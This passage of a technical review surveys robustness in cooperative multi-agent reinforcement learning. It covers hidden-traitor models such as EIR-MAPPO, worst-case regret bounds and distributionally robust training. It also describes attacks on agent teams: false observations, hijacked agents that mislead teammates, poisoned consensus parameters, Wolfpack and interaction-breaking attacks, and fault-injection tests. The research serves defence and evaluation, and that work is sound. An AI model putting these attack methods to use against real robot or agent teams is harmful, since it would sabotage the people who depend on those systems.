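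A single step can also miss the worst case. Suppose a team earns 10 when a partner drives straight, 9.9 when it steers slightly left, 10.1 when it steers slightly right, and 0 when it steers hard right and crashes. The step goes left, where the reward is slightly lower, so training never includes the crash. *ROMAX* (2021), which proposes a tighter approximation, notes that the one-step method gives only an upper bound on the true minimum, so the team may train against a milder worst case than the real one.

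Learned adversaries have a similar weakness. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) found that several defences did well against the adversaries they met in training but failed against worst-case adversaries trained afterwards. The paper suggests that one of these defences, ROM-Q, failed because its training adversaries never became strong enough. The explanation is plausible, though the result favours the paper's own competing method, which uses no adversary in training.

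### Why maximin agents can be too cautious

M3DDPG assumes that all of an agent's partners are hostile at the same time. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) argues that this can be too pessimistic when the agents are cooperating. In Level-Based Foraging, for example, an item that takes two agents to collect is worthless to an agent that expects no help, so the agent has no reason to walk towards it. If both agents expect no help, neither approaches the item, and neither learns that the other would have helped.

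In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues found that large perturbations kept M3DDPG from converging on fully cooperative tasks, so they used the largest perturbation that still allowed full cooperation. *SAJA* (2025), a paper on attacks that uses M3DDPG as a comparison defence, sets the perturbation scale to just 0.001. Training of this kind prepares an agent for a partner whose actions deviate slightly, which is very different from a partner whose controller has crashed.

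Discrete actions make the problem harder because they can't be changed slightly, as the force of a robot's push can. A unit in StarCraft either fires or does not, so Li, Guo and colleagues had to perturb the action probabilities instead.

### Hidden types

Li, Guo and colleagues replace the assumption that everyone is hostile with uncertainty about who is. They study Byzantine agents, meaning team members that may act arbitrarily without the others knowing which members they are. Their model, the Bayesian adversarial robust Dec-POMDP (BARDec-POMDP), gives each agent i a hidden type θ_i, which is 0 if the agent is cooperative and 1 if it is adversarial. An episode runs as follows:

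1. Chance draws the types from a prior distribution p(θ). They stay the same for the whole episode.
2. At each step, every agent chooses an action based on its own history.
3. If θ_i = 1, an adversary's policy π̂ replaces agent i's action with another one.
4. The next state and the shared reward depend on the actions actually carried out.

Li, Guo and colleagues assume that each episode has at most one adversary and that the team's policies no longer change. Finding the most harmful attack on such a team is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which always has a solution.

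The model is an ordinary Dec-POMDP when all types are 0 and describes the assumption behind M3DDPG when all types are 1. Between these extremes, a team can weigh the possible types in two ways. Let V_θ(s) be the expected return from state s when the true types are θ, and let H be the history so far.

- A joint policy is ex ante robust if it maximises E over p(θ) of [ min over π̂ of V_θ(s) ].
- A joint policy is ex interim robust if it maximises E over p(θ | H) of [ min over π̂ of V_θ(s) ].

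Both conditions must hold in every state and after every history. Agents in an ex ante team keep weighting the types by the prior, whatever their teammates do. In an ex interim team, they update the weights with Bayes' rule as they observe their teammates.

The ex ante team is a weaker baseline than the best plan that could be made in advance. Its definition applies the original prior again after every history, which excludes any plan that learns about teammates during the episode. A planner who maximised the prior-weighted return only from the start of the episode, choosing among all policies with memory, would choose a plan that responds to odd behaviour, because odd behaviour is more common in episodes with an adversary.

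### Existence, and why agents may need to act at random

Li, Guo and colleagues prove that both kinds of equilibrium exist if the numbers of agents, states, observations and actions are finite, policies are stationary, the set of types is compact (as any finite set is), and agents may choose actions at random. The last condition matters because a team with a possible traitor may have no optimal deterministic joint policy, whereas an ordinary Dec-POMDP always has one.

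*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) gives a small example. An honest agent and a compromised agent each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 point if the choices differ. If the honest agent always makes the same choice, the compromised agent copies it and the team earns nothing. If the honest agent flips a coin, the team earns 0.5 points on average, whatever the compromised agent does.

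Randomizing its actions helps the team only if the attacker must choose without seeing the result. Sun and Wang prove that when the attacker sees the team's planned actions first, some deterministic policy does as well as any random one. In the BARDec-POMDP, all agents act simultaneously, so randomness can be essential. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore advise against building their method on MADDPG, whose policies are deterministic.

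### Updating a belief about a teammate

Suppose a teammate has a 10% prior probability of being faulty. A faulty teammate acts oddly half the time, and a sound one 5% of the time. A faulty teammate is therefore 0.5/0.05 = 10 times as likely to act oddly as a sound one, so each odd action multiplies the odds of a fault by 10. The odds start at 1 to 9, and three odd actions raise them to 1,000 to 9, a probability of about 99%.

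The assembly line example shows how much the update helps. If this teammate is the only one that could fail, the updated belief replaces p in the earlier formulas, 10(1 − p) for the line and 8 − 2p for working separately.

| Odd actions seen | Belief that the teammate is faulty | Assembly line | Working separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 53% | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.8 | 6.2 |
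| 3 | 99% | 0.1 | 6.0 |

An ex interim team leaves the line after the first odd action, while an ex ante team stays even after the third because it still uses the original figure of 10%.

### How far the dominance result reaches

Li, Guo and colleagues prove that the ex interim policy weakly dominates the ex ante policy as time goes to infinity, meaning that it earns at least as much against the worst adversary whatever the true types are. The proof requires a finite number of types, each with a prior probability above zero. Under Bayes' rule, the belief then converges to the true types, and a team that knows the types can do no worse than one that is still averaging over them.

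The result concerns only the return from a late point onwards, so it does not limit earlier losses. Episodes are often short, and early losses can be permanent. The matrix game in Li, Guo and colleagues' experiments lasts 100 rounds, and in a StarCraft battle, a unit lost while the others are still working out whether a teammate is faulty or hostile does not come back.

Convergence also requires an adversary to behave differently from a sound agent, a condition the theorem does not list. If the adversary imitates a sound agent perfectly, the others have nothing to learn from, and their belief stays at 10% until it attacks. In the assembly-line example, that is low enough to keep the team on the line.

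An adversary can delay detection by behaving well at first. In the example above, a normal action has a probability of 0.5 from a faulty teammate and 0.95 from a sound one, so each normal action multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.53. After ten normal actions, the belief that the teammate is faulty is down to about 0.02%. Three odd actions then raise it only to 15%, still below the 25% at which the team should leave the line, and a fourth raises it to 64%. If the model allowed for imitation, the belief would not have dropped so far, but it still would not have risen before the first attack.

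The proof also treats the ex interim equilibrium as the best joint policy for the true types, so the dominance argument does not cover the worse equilibria in which a team can get stuck. The theorem is a good reason to give agents a way to learn about their teammates, but it doesn't guarantee a higher return in any particular episode.

### Testing the method

The algorithm that Li, Guo and colleagues derive, EIR-MAPPO (ex interim robust MAPPO), adds a belief about the agents' types to each agent's input. Calculating this belief with Bayes' rule would require knowing the other agents' policies, which a deployed agent does not. Instead, a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, learns to estimate the types from the agent's history, using the true types that the simulator provides during training. Half the training episodes have no adversary, and the other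 half have one, with each agent equally likely to be chosen.

The adversary learns alongside the team but gets more updates, so that the team always faces a nearly optimal attack. Li, Guo and colleagues prove that this arrangement converges to an ex interim equilibrium with probability 1, but only under restrictive assumptions, including that a globally stable equilibrium exists. Training was unstable in the matrix game when the adversary had a higher learning rate, so they kept the rates similar and updated the team only in every fifth or tenth round of training.

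They tested the method in three environments. In the matrix game, two agents must choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other. In Level-Based Foraging, four agents collect food on a 12 × 12 grid. In StarCraft, four units fight three enemies, so one traitor leaves three loyal units against three enemies. After training, they froze each team and trained a new PPO attacker to control one member. They repeated this for every member with five random seeds, giving 10 attacks on each method in the matrix game and 20 in each of the other two environments.

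EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest return possible under attack in all three environments: 50 in the matrix game, 1.0 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft. It matched a version given the true types, and it performed about as well as ordinary MAPPO when there was no attacker. The return of 50 fits the argument about randomness, since an agent that flips a coin in each of 100 rounds will coordinate in about half of them.

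Li, Guo and colleagues also tried teammates that acted at random, noise in one agent's observations, and attackers trained against a different algorithm. Averaged over all the disturbances, EIR-MAPPO's return was higher than the baselines' by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft. EIR-MAPPO withstood noisy observations without having been trained on them. Li, Guo and colleagues explain that a false observation does harm by changing an agent's action, and EIR-MAPPO agents had learned to deal with teammates' bad actions. RMAAC, which was designed for false observations, did not cope with bad actions.

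In the StarCraft battles, the other teams lost when the traitor misled its teammates. In the MADDPG and M3DDPG teams, the traitor walked away from the fight and drew two teammates after it, which left one unit facing three enemies. The deception was subtler in the team trained with a MAPPO variant for ex ante robustness. There, the traitor advanced as if to help, two half-healthy units fell back, and the enemy killed a weaker unit that they had left exposed.

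This ex ante variant is the most informative comparison because it is EIR-MAPPO without the belief. But in the published settings, neither method's policy network has memory. Only the belief network does, so removing the belief also removes the memory. Some of EIR-MAPPO's advantage may therefore come from having memory rather than from the belief itself, and an ex ante policy with a recurrent network would have shown how much.

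The attackers could learn to behave well first and attack later, so the results are some evidence against the worry about imitation. The evidence is not conclusive, because PPO may not have found the best attack, and an attacker that waits in a short battle has less time to do damage. The setting also favoured the defence. There was never more than one traitor, as in training. Traitors in StarCraft could not shoot their teammates, and the experimenters switched off collisions in foraging so that a traitor could not block anyone's path.

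### Learning while the attacker may be hiding

EIR-MAPPO trains in a simulator, where the designers control the adversary and can make it as harmful as possible. Sun and Wang study what a team can learn while operating against an attacker that can behave arbitrarily. In their model, a central controller sees the full state and plans an action for every agent. A fixed group of compromised agents sees the plan and may secretly replace its own actions. The controller observes its plan, the reward and the next state, but not which agents are compromised or what they did.

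The controller plays K episodes. Let W(π) be the return that policy π guarantees against the worst attack, and let v* be the highest such guarantee. Sun and Wang measure the total shortfall, which they call security regret:

Σ_k ( v* − W(π_k) ) = Σ_k ( v* − m_k ) + Σ_k ( m_k − W(π_k) )

where m_k is the expected return in episode k under the attack that actually took place. A learner can reduce the first sum on the right, because it observes returns. The second sum, the response gap, measures how much worse the attacker could have done, and the data may contain no trace of it.

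The proof that the gap is unavoidable uses a one-step game. Suppose a warehouse robot chooses between two aisles, one always passable and the other one that its compromised partner can block. As long as the partner blocks nothing, both aisles earn 1 point every time, so the robot cannot discover which is safe. It is exposed half the time if it picks at random, and if it always picks the same aisle, that aisle may be the unsafe one. For any algorithm, there is a version of the game in which its expected security regret is at least K/2, even though its actual returns are perfect. This holds even if the robot knows that its partner is compromised, so detecting the compromise would not help.

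For the part that can be learned, Sun and Wang prove that the expected security regret is at most

Õ( H²S√(AK) ) + expected response gap

H is the number of steps per episode, S is the number of states, A is the number of joint actions, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. The first term divided by K falls as 1/√K, so halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many episodes. If the attacker always does as much damage as it can, the gap is zero and the average shortfall goes to zero, which makes such an attacker easier to learn from than one that holds back.

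The guarantee describes a rate of learning and is far from practical use. With the published constants, a tiny problem with 10 steps, 10 states and 4 joint actions needs roughly 80 billion episodes before the first term drops below the trivial limit HK. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. The algorithm relies on a planning subroutine for which Sun and Wang give no efficient method. The compromised group must also stay the same throughout.

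### When the environment is uncertain instead

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* addresses a different risk, that the real environment will not match the simulator. It maximises the return under the worst environment model in a set of size ρ around the training model.

This goal is hard to divide among agents that act separately. If each agent prepares for the model that is worst for itself, the agents' individual best actions may no longer form the best joint action. For example, one heating controller might prepare for a cold spell and another for a heatwave, and their combined actions would suit neither. The paper proves that the individual best actions again form the best joint action if all agents use the same model, the one that is worst for the team when it takes its best robust joint action. The result applies to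 VDN, QMIX and the related method QTRAN, which learns a separate value function for joint actions.

If the real environment lies inside the set, the robust values cannot exceed the true ones, so the team can expect to do at least as well as predicted. The theory assumes that the agents' observations together reveal the full state, that the individual values can represent the team's value under every model in the set, and that the worst model can be chosen separately for each history and joint action.

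One version of the set, called ρ-contamination, assumes that with probability ρ anything at all may happen next. If the worst outcome is a failed state worth nothing, the training target becomes

r + γ(1 − ρ) E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

which is the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor. The team plans as if each step carried a probability ρ of ending everything. Another version allows any model whose next-step probabilities differ from the original by at most ρ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event.

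The experiments trained controllers for a building's heating and cooling under one set of conditions and tested them under others. These are the normalised returns, averaged over five runs, for ordinary training and for robust training with the total-variation set.

| Test conditions | Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New season | Ordinary | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.816 |
| New season | Robust | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.861 |
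| New season and climate | Ordinary | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| New season and climate | Robust | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |

The gain for VDN under the larger shift is well outside the noise, but the gain of 0.042 for QMIX could be noise, because both averages have standard errors of about 0.05. An older robust method scored 0.624 with VDN, about the same as the new method, but with QMIX and QTRAN it did worse than ordinary training. In StarCraft, with noise added to the enemies' observed positions, the win rate first rose with ρ and then fell as the teams became too cautious. Too large a set therefore causes the same problem as too large a perturbation in M3DDPG.

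A set of environment models can represent some partner failures. If a partner glitches independently with probability 0.02 at each step, the next state follows the usual distribution 98% of the time and some other distribution 2% of the time, which is exactly ρ-contamination with ρ = 0.02. This does not work well for a partner that someone has taken over. If transitions are deterministic, one replaced action can lead to a state that has probability zero under the original model. The set contains a model in which that state is certain to follow only if ρ = 1, and the target above then reduces to the immediate reward r, so the team stops planning ahead. The set also covers only changes to the next state, but a replaced action can change the immediate reward too.

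Sun and Wang show that the two problems still have a common form. When the attacker sees the plan and can interfere any number of times, their model is exactly a robust planning problem whose uncertainty set contains all mixtures of the outcomes the attacker can cause. But this set need not surround any normal model, and the learner does not know it in advance. Most work on robust learning also assumes data from the undisturbed environment, while a team with a hidden traitor has only data that the traitor helped produce.

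A bad partner also stays the same agent from one step to the next. In the BARDec-POMDP, types are fixed for the whole episode, so each odd action is a reason to trust that teammate less from then on. The environment sets let the worst case change freely at every step, so a bad outcome now is no evidence about later ones.

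## Experiments with attackers trained against a team

Once a team's trained policies are fixed, anyone who can run the simulator can train an attacker against the team. The attacker usually learns much as the team did, except that its reward rises when the team's falls. Depending on the experiment, the attacker can change one agent's observations or actions, the messages or parameters that agents exchange, or the links through which agents help each other.

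A team that wins 90% of its battles under one attack might win 10% under a better one, so any single test gives only an upper limit on the team's worst-case performance. A weak attacker can make a defence look strong, especially if the team trained against that attacker.

### False observations for one agent

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) reports the earliest of these experiments, an attack on a QMIX team in StarCraft that falsified what one of its five units observed. Each side had two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. The victim, one of the team's Stalkers, received 96 numbers at each step, scaled from −1 to 1, and the attacker could alter them.

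An attack on a cooperative team has to lower the team's long-term reward, whereas an attack on an image classifier only has to produce a wrong label. A Stalker that shoots one enemy when its policy would have chosen another has made an error, but the team may still win. Lin and colleagues first tried the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every input slightly in the direction that most disturbs the network's output. The team still won 28.7% of its games under this attack, compared with 3.4% when the Stalker acted at random.

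QMIX's own value estimates were only a rough guide to which actions would do the most harm, because they assume that every agent takes its best action. The attack therefore had two steps:

1. A learned policy chose the Stalker's most damaging action, treating the other four units as part of the environment. Training this policy required only the ability to run the game and observe the results.
2. The attacker then adjusted the Stalker's observation until its own network selected that action. This step required the network's parameters. It changed two numbers at a time, because changing one tended to raise or lower the Q-values of all the actions together.

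| Source of the Stalker's actions | Team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its trained policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random choice | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| The action with its lowest Q-value | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| The learned worst policy | 9.39 | 0% |
| Its trained policy, with false observations | 9.38 | 0% |

False observations did as much damage as direct control. The changes to the 96 numbers added up to 8.3 per step on average, or about 0.09 each. Smaller changes often failed because the Stalker's network gave the most damaging actions much lower values than its top-valued action. With the smallest adjustment size, the team won 83% of its games when the attacker aimed for the learned worst action, and 2% when it aimed for the action with the lowest Q-value.

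The row for random choice matters most for judging the result. When a Stalker acts at random, as if its controller had failed, the team already loses nearly every game, and the trained attacker lowers the win rate by only the remaining 3.4 percentage points. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how heavily this team depends on each unit in an even fight than of the danger of a skilled attacker.

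### Control of one agent's actions

Falsifying observations in this way requires access to the victim's network and sensors. Someone who has hijacked one robot may lack that access to the others, but can control how the hijacked robot behaves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) designed an attack for this situation in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*. Several of them also worked on EIR-MAPPO, the defence described in the previous section.

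In Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI), the attacker controls one agent and cannot choose which. It does not know its teammates' networks or rewards. It has access to the full state of the game while it trains in a simulator, but afterwards it has only its own agent's observations.

A hijacked agent can always stop helping. AMI aims to make the other agents act badly as well, so the attacker needs a measure of its influence on them. One common measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X:

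I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a teammate moves left or right with equal probability, H(X) is 1 bit. If the teammate always copies the attacker's last move, knowing that move removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information is also 1 bit.

This measure has a loophole, because mutual information also rises when the attacker adapts to its teammates. An attacker that fires whenever its teammates are about to fire makes their actions easy to predict without changing them. AMI removes the term H(X | Y), which rewards this behaviour, and replaces general uncertainty with a specific target for each teammate. The attacker's reward becomes

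r_AMI = r_attack + λ × Σ_i closeness(predicted next action of i, target action for i)

where r_attack is the reward for harming the team, and λ sets the weight on influence. A neural network predicts each teammate's next action, averaged over the actions that the attacker might take.

A second learner chooses the targets. Its reward is also r_attack, so over many episodes it finds combinations of actions that are bad for the team, even if each action looks harmless by itself. It also adapts to how easily the attacker can influence each teammate. It uses the full state and is needed only during training.

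Li and colleagues attacked ordinary MAPPO teams in six StarCraft tasks and six tasks in which agents control the joints of a simulated robot to make it move as fast as possible. AMI did better than four earlier attacks in 10 of the 12 tasks. In a battle of ten marines against eleven, the attacker drew some of its teammates off the direct route, so the team arrived in two groups and the first faced the whole enemy force alone. The marines also spread their fire over several enemies instead of concentrating on one.

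They then tested the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. The attacker trained in simulation and kept a fixed policy on the real robot. Under the earlier attacks, the hijacked robot drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. Under AMI, the hijacked robot misled one of the nine into joining it, but most of the group still met. Over ten physical runs per method, AMI's average score was 5.43 higher than that of the best earlier attack, and the difference was statistically significant. The score was based on the distances between all the robots, so the attacker earned part of it just by driving away.

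AMI has the more realistic threat model of the two attacks, but its tests include no defended teams, so they don't show whether a team trained to expect a traitor would resist it.

### Corrupted messages and shared parameters

If agents communicate, an attacker can alter genuine messages or learn to write harmful ones. Li and colleagues note that these attacks do not apply to teams that send no messages, as is commonly assumed in mainstream algorithms, including QMIX, MADDPG and MAPPO.

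Some teams communicate during training because they have no central trainer. In consensus-based learning, each agent has a private reward, and the team tries to maximise the average of these rewards. Each agent keeps its own estimates of this average and of the value of each state. It repeatedly updates the parameters of these estimates from its own experience, sends them to its neighbours, and replaces them with a weighted average of its own and theirs. Over time the agents agree on estimates for the whole team without revealing their rewards.

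*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) studies what happens if one agent skips the averaging by ignoring the parameters it receives while still sending its own. The attacker needs to know only what every team member knows. It optimises its own reward, which it may also falsify. The paper proves that the other agents' estimates then converge to the values for the attacker's reward alone, so the whole team learns to maximise that reward.

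A simplified case with two agents shows why. Suppose an honest agent always receives a reward of 0 and the attacker always receives 10, so the true average is 5. In each round, the honest agent moves its estimate x a fraction α of the way towards 0, then averages the result with the attacker's estimate of 10. It settles where

x = ((1 − α)x + 10) / 2, which gives x = 10 / (1 + α)

The estimate is 9.1 for α = 0.1 and 9.9 for α = 0.01. The algorithm shrinks α towards zero during training, so the honest agent's own reward ends up with no weight. If both agents averaged, they would settle at 5.

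The proof covers a single attacker and estimates that are linear in a fixed set of features. An agent that optimizes only its own reward and ignores the other agents' parameters has the same effect even if it isn't designed to cause harm, so the attack can also be seen as a change in incentives.

In one earlier remedy, each agent discards the H largest and H smallest values it receives for every parameter, where H is the number of attackers it should withstand. An attacker can still shift many parameters slightly. If an estimate is the sum of 100 parameters and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the estimate is off by 10.

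*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) closes this gap. An agent converts each neighbour's parameters into a single number, the estimation error they imply in the current situation. It then discards the H largest and H smallest of these numbers and uses the average of the rest to update its own parameters. The attacker can send any parameters, but they affect the update only through one number, which the agent discards if it is extreme.

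The paper proves that the cooperative agents' estimates converge to a bounded common value if no cooperative agent has more than H attackers among its neighbours and the network is (2H + 1)-robust. This means that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with 2H + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Even a fully connected network needs at least five agents to withstand one attacker.

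The policies also converge to the neighbourhood of a local optimum, as long as the attackers' policies eventually stop changing. This guarantee is limited because the neighbourhood can be wide. The method protects only what agents learn from one another's parameters. An attacker can still block a corridor or drop a box, and the other agents learn the best policy they can given that behaviour.

### Attacks on the agents that come to help

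Many defences for teams with a central trainer add an attacker to the training episodes. ROMANCE (2023) trains a team against a varied population of attackers. An evolutionary procedure favours attackers that reduce the team's return and differ from one another. Each attacker forces one agent at a time to take its action with the lowest Q-value. This attack is called EGA, short for evolutionary generation of attackers.

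ERNIE, also from 2023, instead penalises policies that react strongly to small changes in an observation o. The penalty is

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( π(o + δ), π(o) )

where δ is a change no larger than ε, and D measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that attacks on one agent at a time are too easy to counter. The other agents learn to rescue the victim, for example by healing it or standing guard. The Wolfpack attack therefore targets the rescuers:

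1. A learned model of the game predicts when an attack would reduce the team's estimated value most.
2. At about that time, the attacker picks an agent at random and forces it to take the action with the lowest estimated value for the team.
3. The attacker calculates how a learning update would change the other agents' Q-values in response. It treats the agents whose preferences change most as the likely rescuers.
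4. For the next three steps, it forces those agents to take harmful actions too.

This attacker has far more information than AMI's, since it uses the full state and the team's planned actions and value functions. On most maps, it could make only one or two of these four-step attacks per battle.

WALL (Wolfpack-Adversarial Learning for MARL) is a defence that trains a team under this attack. Lee and colleagues compared it with other methods on six StarCraft maps, with five training runs each. These are the average win rates in per cent.

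| Training method | No attack | Random actions | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| QMIX with random actions | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

ROMANCE looks strong against EGA, the attack it trained on, but loses 28 points under Wolfpack. Training with randomly chosen actions, which needs no learned attacker, gave a slightly higher win rate under Wolfpack than ROMANCE did. Training against an elaborate attacker therefore doesn't guarantee broader protection.

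Wolfpack can change several agents' actions at once, while EGA changes only one agent's, so Wolfpack might do more damage only because it attacks more agents. To check this, Lee and colleagues attacked the same number of agents but chose the times and follow-up targets at random. This did less damage than Wolfpack on the two maps they tested, so the choice of targets and timing matters.

WALL won more than 93% of its battles under every attack in the table, including EGA, which it had not trained on. The test attackers used different random seeds from the training attackers but were still similar in kind.

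### Breaking the links between two groups

A year later, *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, introduced an attack that defeats WALL. Wolfpack and EGA search for actions with a low estimated value, whereas the new attack searches for ways to stop agents from influencing one another. Interaction-breaking adversarial learning (IBAL) is the defence that trains agents against this attack.

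The attacker divides the team into two groups and uses mutual information to measure how much group 2's actions affect group 1:

I(o₁′, a₁; a₂ | τ) = I(o₁′; a₂ | a₁, τ) + I(a₁; a₂ | τ)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the actions of the two groups, o₁′ is what group 1 observes next, and τ is the history so far. The first term on the right measures how much group 2's actions affect what group 1 observes next. The second measures how closely the two groups coordinate their actions. AMI's attacker tries to increase its own influence over its teammates, while this attacker tries to reduce the two groups' influence on each other.

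To reduce the first term, the attacker masks observations by setting some of their entries to zero. An entry that is always zero carries no information about anyone's actions. The attacker estimates the mutual information for each entry separately and masks the entries with the highest scores, because searching for the best combination is impractical. In a team of eight marines, each marine observes 80 numbers, and there are more than 10²² ways to mask 35 of them. In an example with one agent in group 1 and seven in group 2, the masked entries were the ones that described the other seven.

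To reduce the second term, the attacker has a set probability at each step of replacing group 1's actions with those that have the least mutual information with group 2's actions. This usually makes the units retreat. Attacks based on QMIX's values often made units move back and forth, because those values are unreliable for any action other than the best one. Lin and colleagues had encountered the same weakness in 2020.

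IBAL trains a team under both parts of the attack. Each episode starts with a new random division of the agents into two groups, and the masking keeps each group from seeing the other properly. The action attacks become more frequent as the team's success rate reaches 80%.

Lee and colleagues prove that when the attacker is fixed, the attacked game is equivalent to an ordinary Dec-POMDP with different dynamics. Standard algorithms can therefore train the team without modification. The proof covers any fixed attacker that changes observations and actions, but it does not guarantee that a team trained against one attacker will withstand another.

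### How the defences fared against unfamiliar attacks

Lee and colleagues trained every method for 10 million steps, starting from a QMIX team already trained for 1 million, and tested five random seeds on each of six StarCraft maps. These percentages are the published win rates averaged over the six maps.

| Training method | FGSM | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 74 | 68 | 40 | 6 |
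| QMIX with FGSM | 97 | 71 | 61 | 9 |
| ERNIE | 85 | 72 | 55 | 7 |
| ROMANCE | 84 | 89 | 64 | 14 |
| WALL | 89 | 92 | 92 | 14 |
| IBAL | 93 | 93 | 86 | 86 |

WALL, which had seemed to solve the problem, won only 0% to 26% of its battles under the new interaction-breaking attack, depending on the map. QMIX trained with FGSM also did much worse under this attack, winning 9% of its battles compared with 97% under FGSM.

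IBAL's protection is broader. It had the highest win rate under EGA on all six maps without having trained on that attack, although some of the margins are tiny. On the largest map, its win rate was 92.7% and WALL's was 92.4%, and both results varied by at least 5 points between seeds. WALL still did better than IBAL under Wolfpack on four of the six maps, and FGSM training did better than IBAL under FGSM on five.

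The last column is not directly comparable with the others, because Wolfpack lasts only a few steps per battle, while the interaction-breaking attack can mask observations and change actions throughout. On the three maps with the smallest teams, the settings imply that the attacked unit loses control of its actions at every step. WALL had also never trained with masked observations. Its collapse shows that it does not protect against this kind of disturbance, but part of the drop probably comes from the size of the disturbance rather than the attack's focus on links between agents.

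IBAL's own 86% calls for the same caution as WALL's earlier 93%, because IBAL faced only random noise, the attack it trained on, and three older attacks. Unlike the attackers in the AMI and EIR-MAPPO experiments, none of these attackers could learn its actions freely by trial and error against the finished team.

IBAL also worked with another learning algorithm and in other environments. With MAPPO in place of QMIX, IBAL teams won 95% to 97% of their battles under the interaction-breaking attack on three maps, compared with 5% to 11% for ordinary MAPPO. In Level-Based Foraging with 15 agents, IBAL's success rate under attack was 96%, compared with 54% to 67% for the other methods. Results were weaker in SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft challenge with random teams and starting positions. IBAL won 33% to 50% of its battles there, still more than the alternatives. These extra comparisons did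 not include WALL, ROMANCE or ERNIE.

### Tests with disabled allies

Lee and colleagues also disabled one or two randomly chosen units, which then stood still for the whole battle. This is a more independent test than another trained attack, because no method had trained on exactly this failure and nobody designed it to suit a particular defence. These are the win rates in per cent.

| Map | Units in team | Disabled | QMIX | ROMANCE | WALL | IBAL |
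|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 3 | 1 | 5.2 | 55.4 | 37.5 | 93.5 |
| 2s3z | 5 | 1 | 0 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 81.7 |
| 8m | 8 | 1 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 25.4 | 87.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 1 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 80.2 | 99.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 2 | 35.4 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 71.0 |
| MMM | 10 | 1 | 51.0 | 71.9 | 77.1 | 92.7 |
| MMM | 10 | 2 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 27.1 | 58.1 |

On 2s3z, the map that Lin and colleagues used, WALL won 92.7% of its battles under Wolfpack but only 7.3% with one unit disabled. A team can therefore withstand a sophisticated attack that lasts a few steps and still fail when a teammate is disabled. Tests on many more teams, covered later, measure how well robustness to one disturbance predicts robustness to another.

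IBAL's advantage here is much larger than the variation between seeds, and its teams visibly reorganised. On 8m, injured marines fell back while a healthier one held the front, and the survivors then concentrated their fire on one enemy. However, the failure has something in common with IBAL's training, because a unit that retreats and that its teammates cannot see is similar to one that is missing.

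Results were more mixed when the change was less like the training attack. When all the team's units started with 20% less health, IBAL won 20.0% of its battles on 8m and WALL won 1.7%, but on 2s3z WALL won slightly more than IBAL, 60.7% to 59.3%. On 3m, both won less than 5%.

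## Experiments with malfunctioning and missing teammates

An attacker can wait for the worst moment to act, whereas a malfunction happens whenever hardware or software breaks. Results therefore depend heavily on which kind of failure the experimenter simulates, and a team that copes well with one kind may never have encountered another.

### Designing a fault

The experimenter has to decide which agent fails, how it behaves while broken, how long the fault lasts, and whether the team has trained with the same kind of fault. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, only one particular agent ever fails. At the middle level, the agent that may fail changes at random at every step. At the hardest level, any agent may fail, several may fail at once, and the test faults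 differ from the training faults.

A broken agent may stop, act at random or do active harm. Even stopping can hinder teammates, since a robot that stops in a narrow aisle blocks it. To model harmful faults, Mguni and colleagues make the broken agent choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(−Q), so actions with low values are the most likely. The harm depends on the scale of the rewards. If three actions have values of 9, 8 and 1, the broken agent takes the worst one 99.9% of the time. If the values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, as they might be in a foraging task with a maximum return of 1, it takes the worst one only 51% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice.

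In these tests, a fault occurs with probability p at each step and lasts for that step. If the same agent is always the one at risk and p = 0.2, a run of faulty steps lasts 1.25 steps on average, and a run of ten or more is extremely rare. Such faults resemble a loose connection, so the tests provide little evidence about robots that have crashed permanently, like the units that stood still for whole battles in IBAL's tests.

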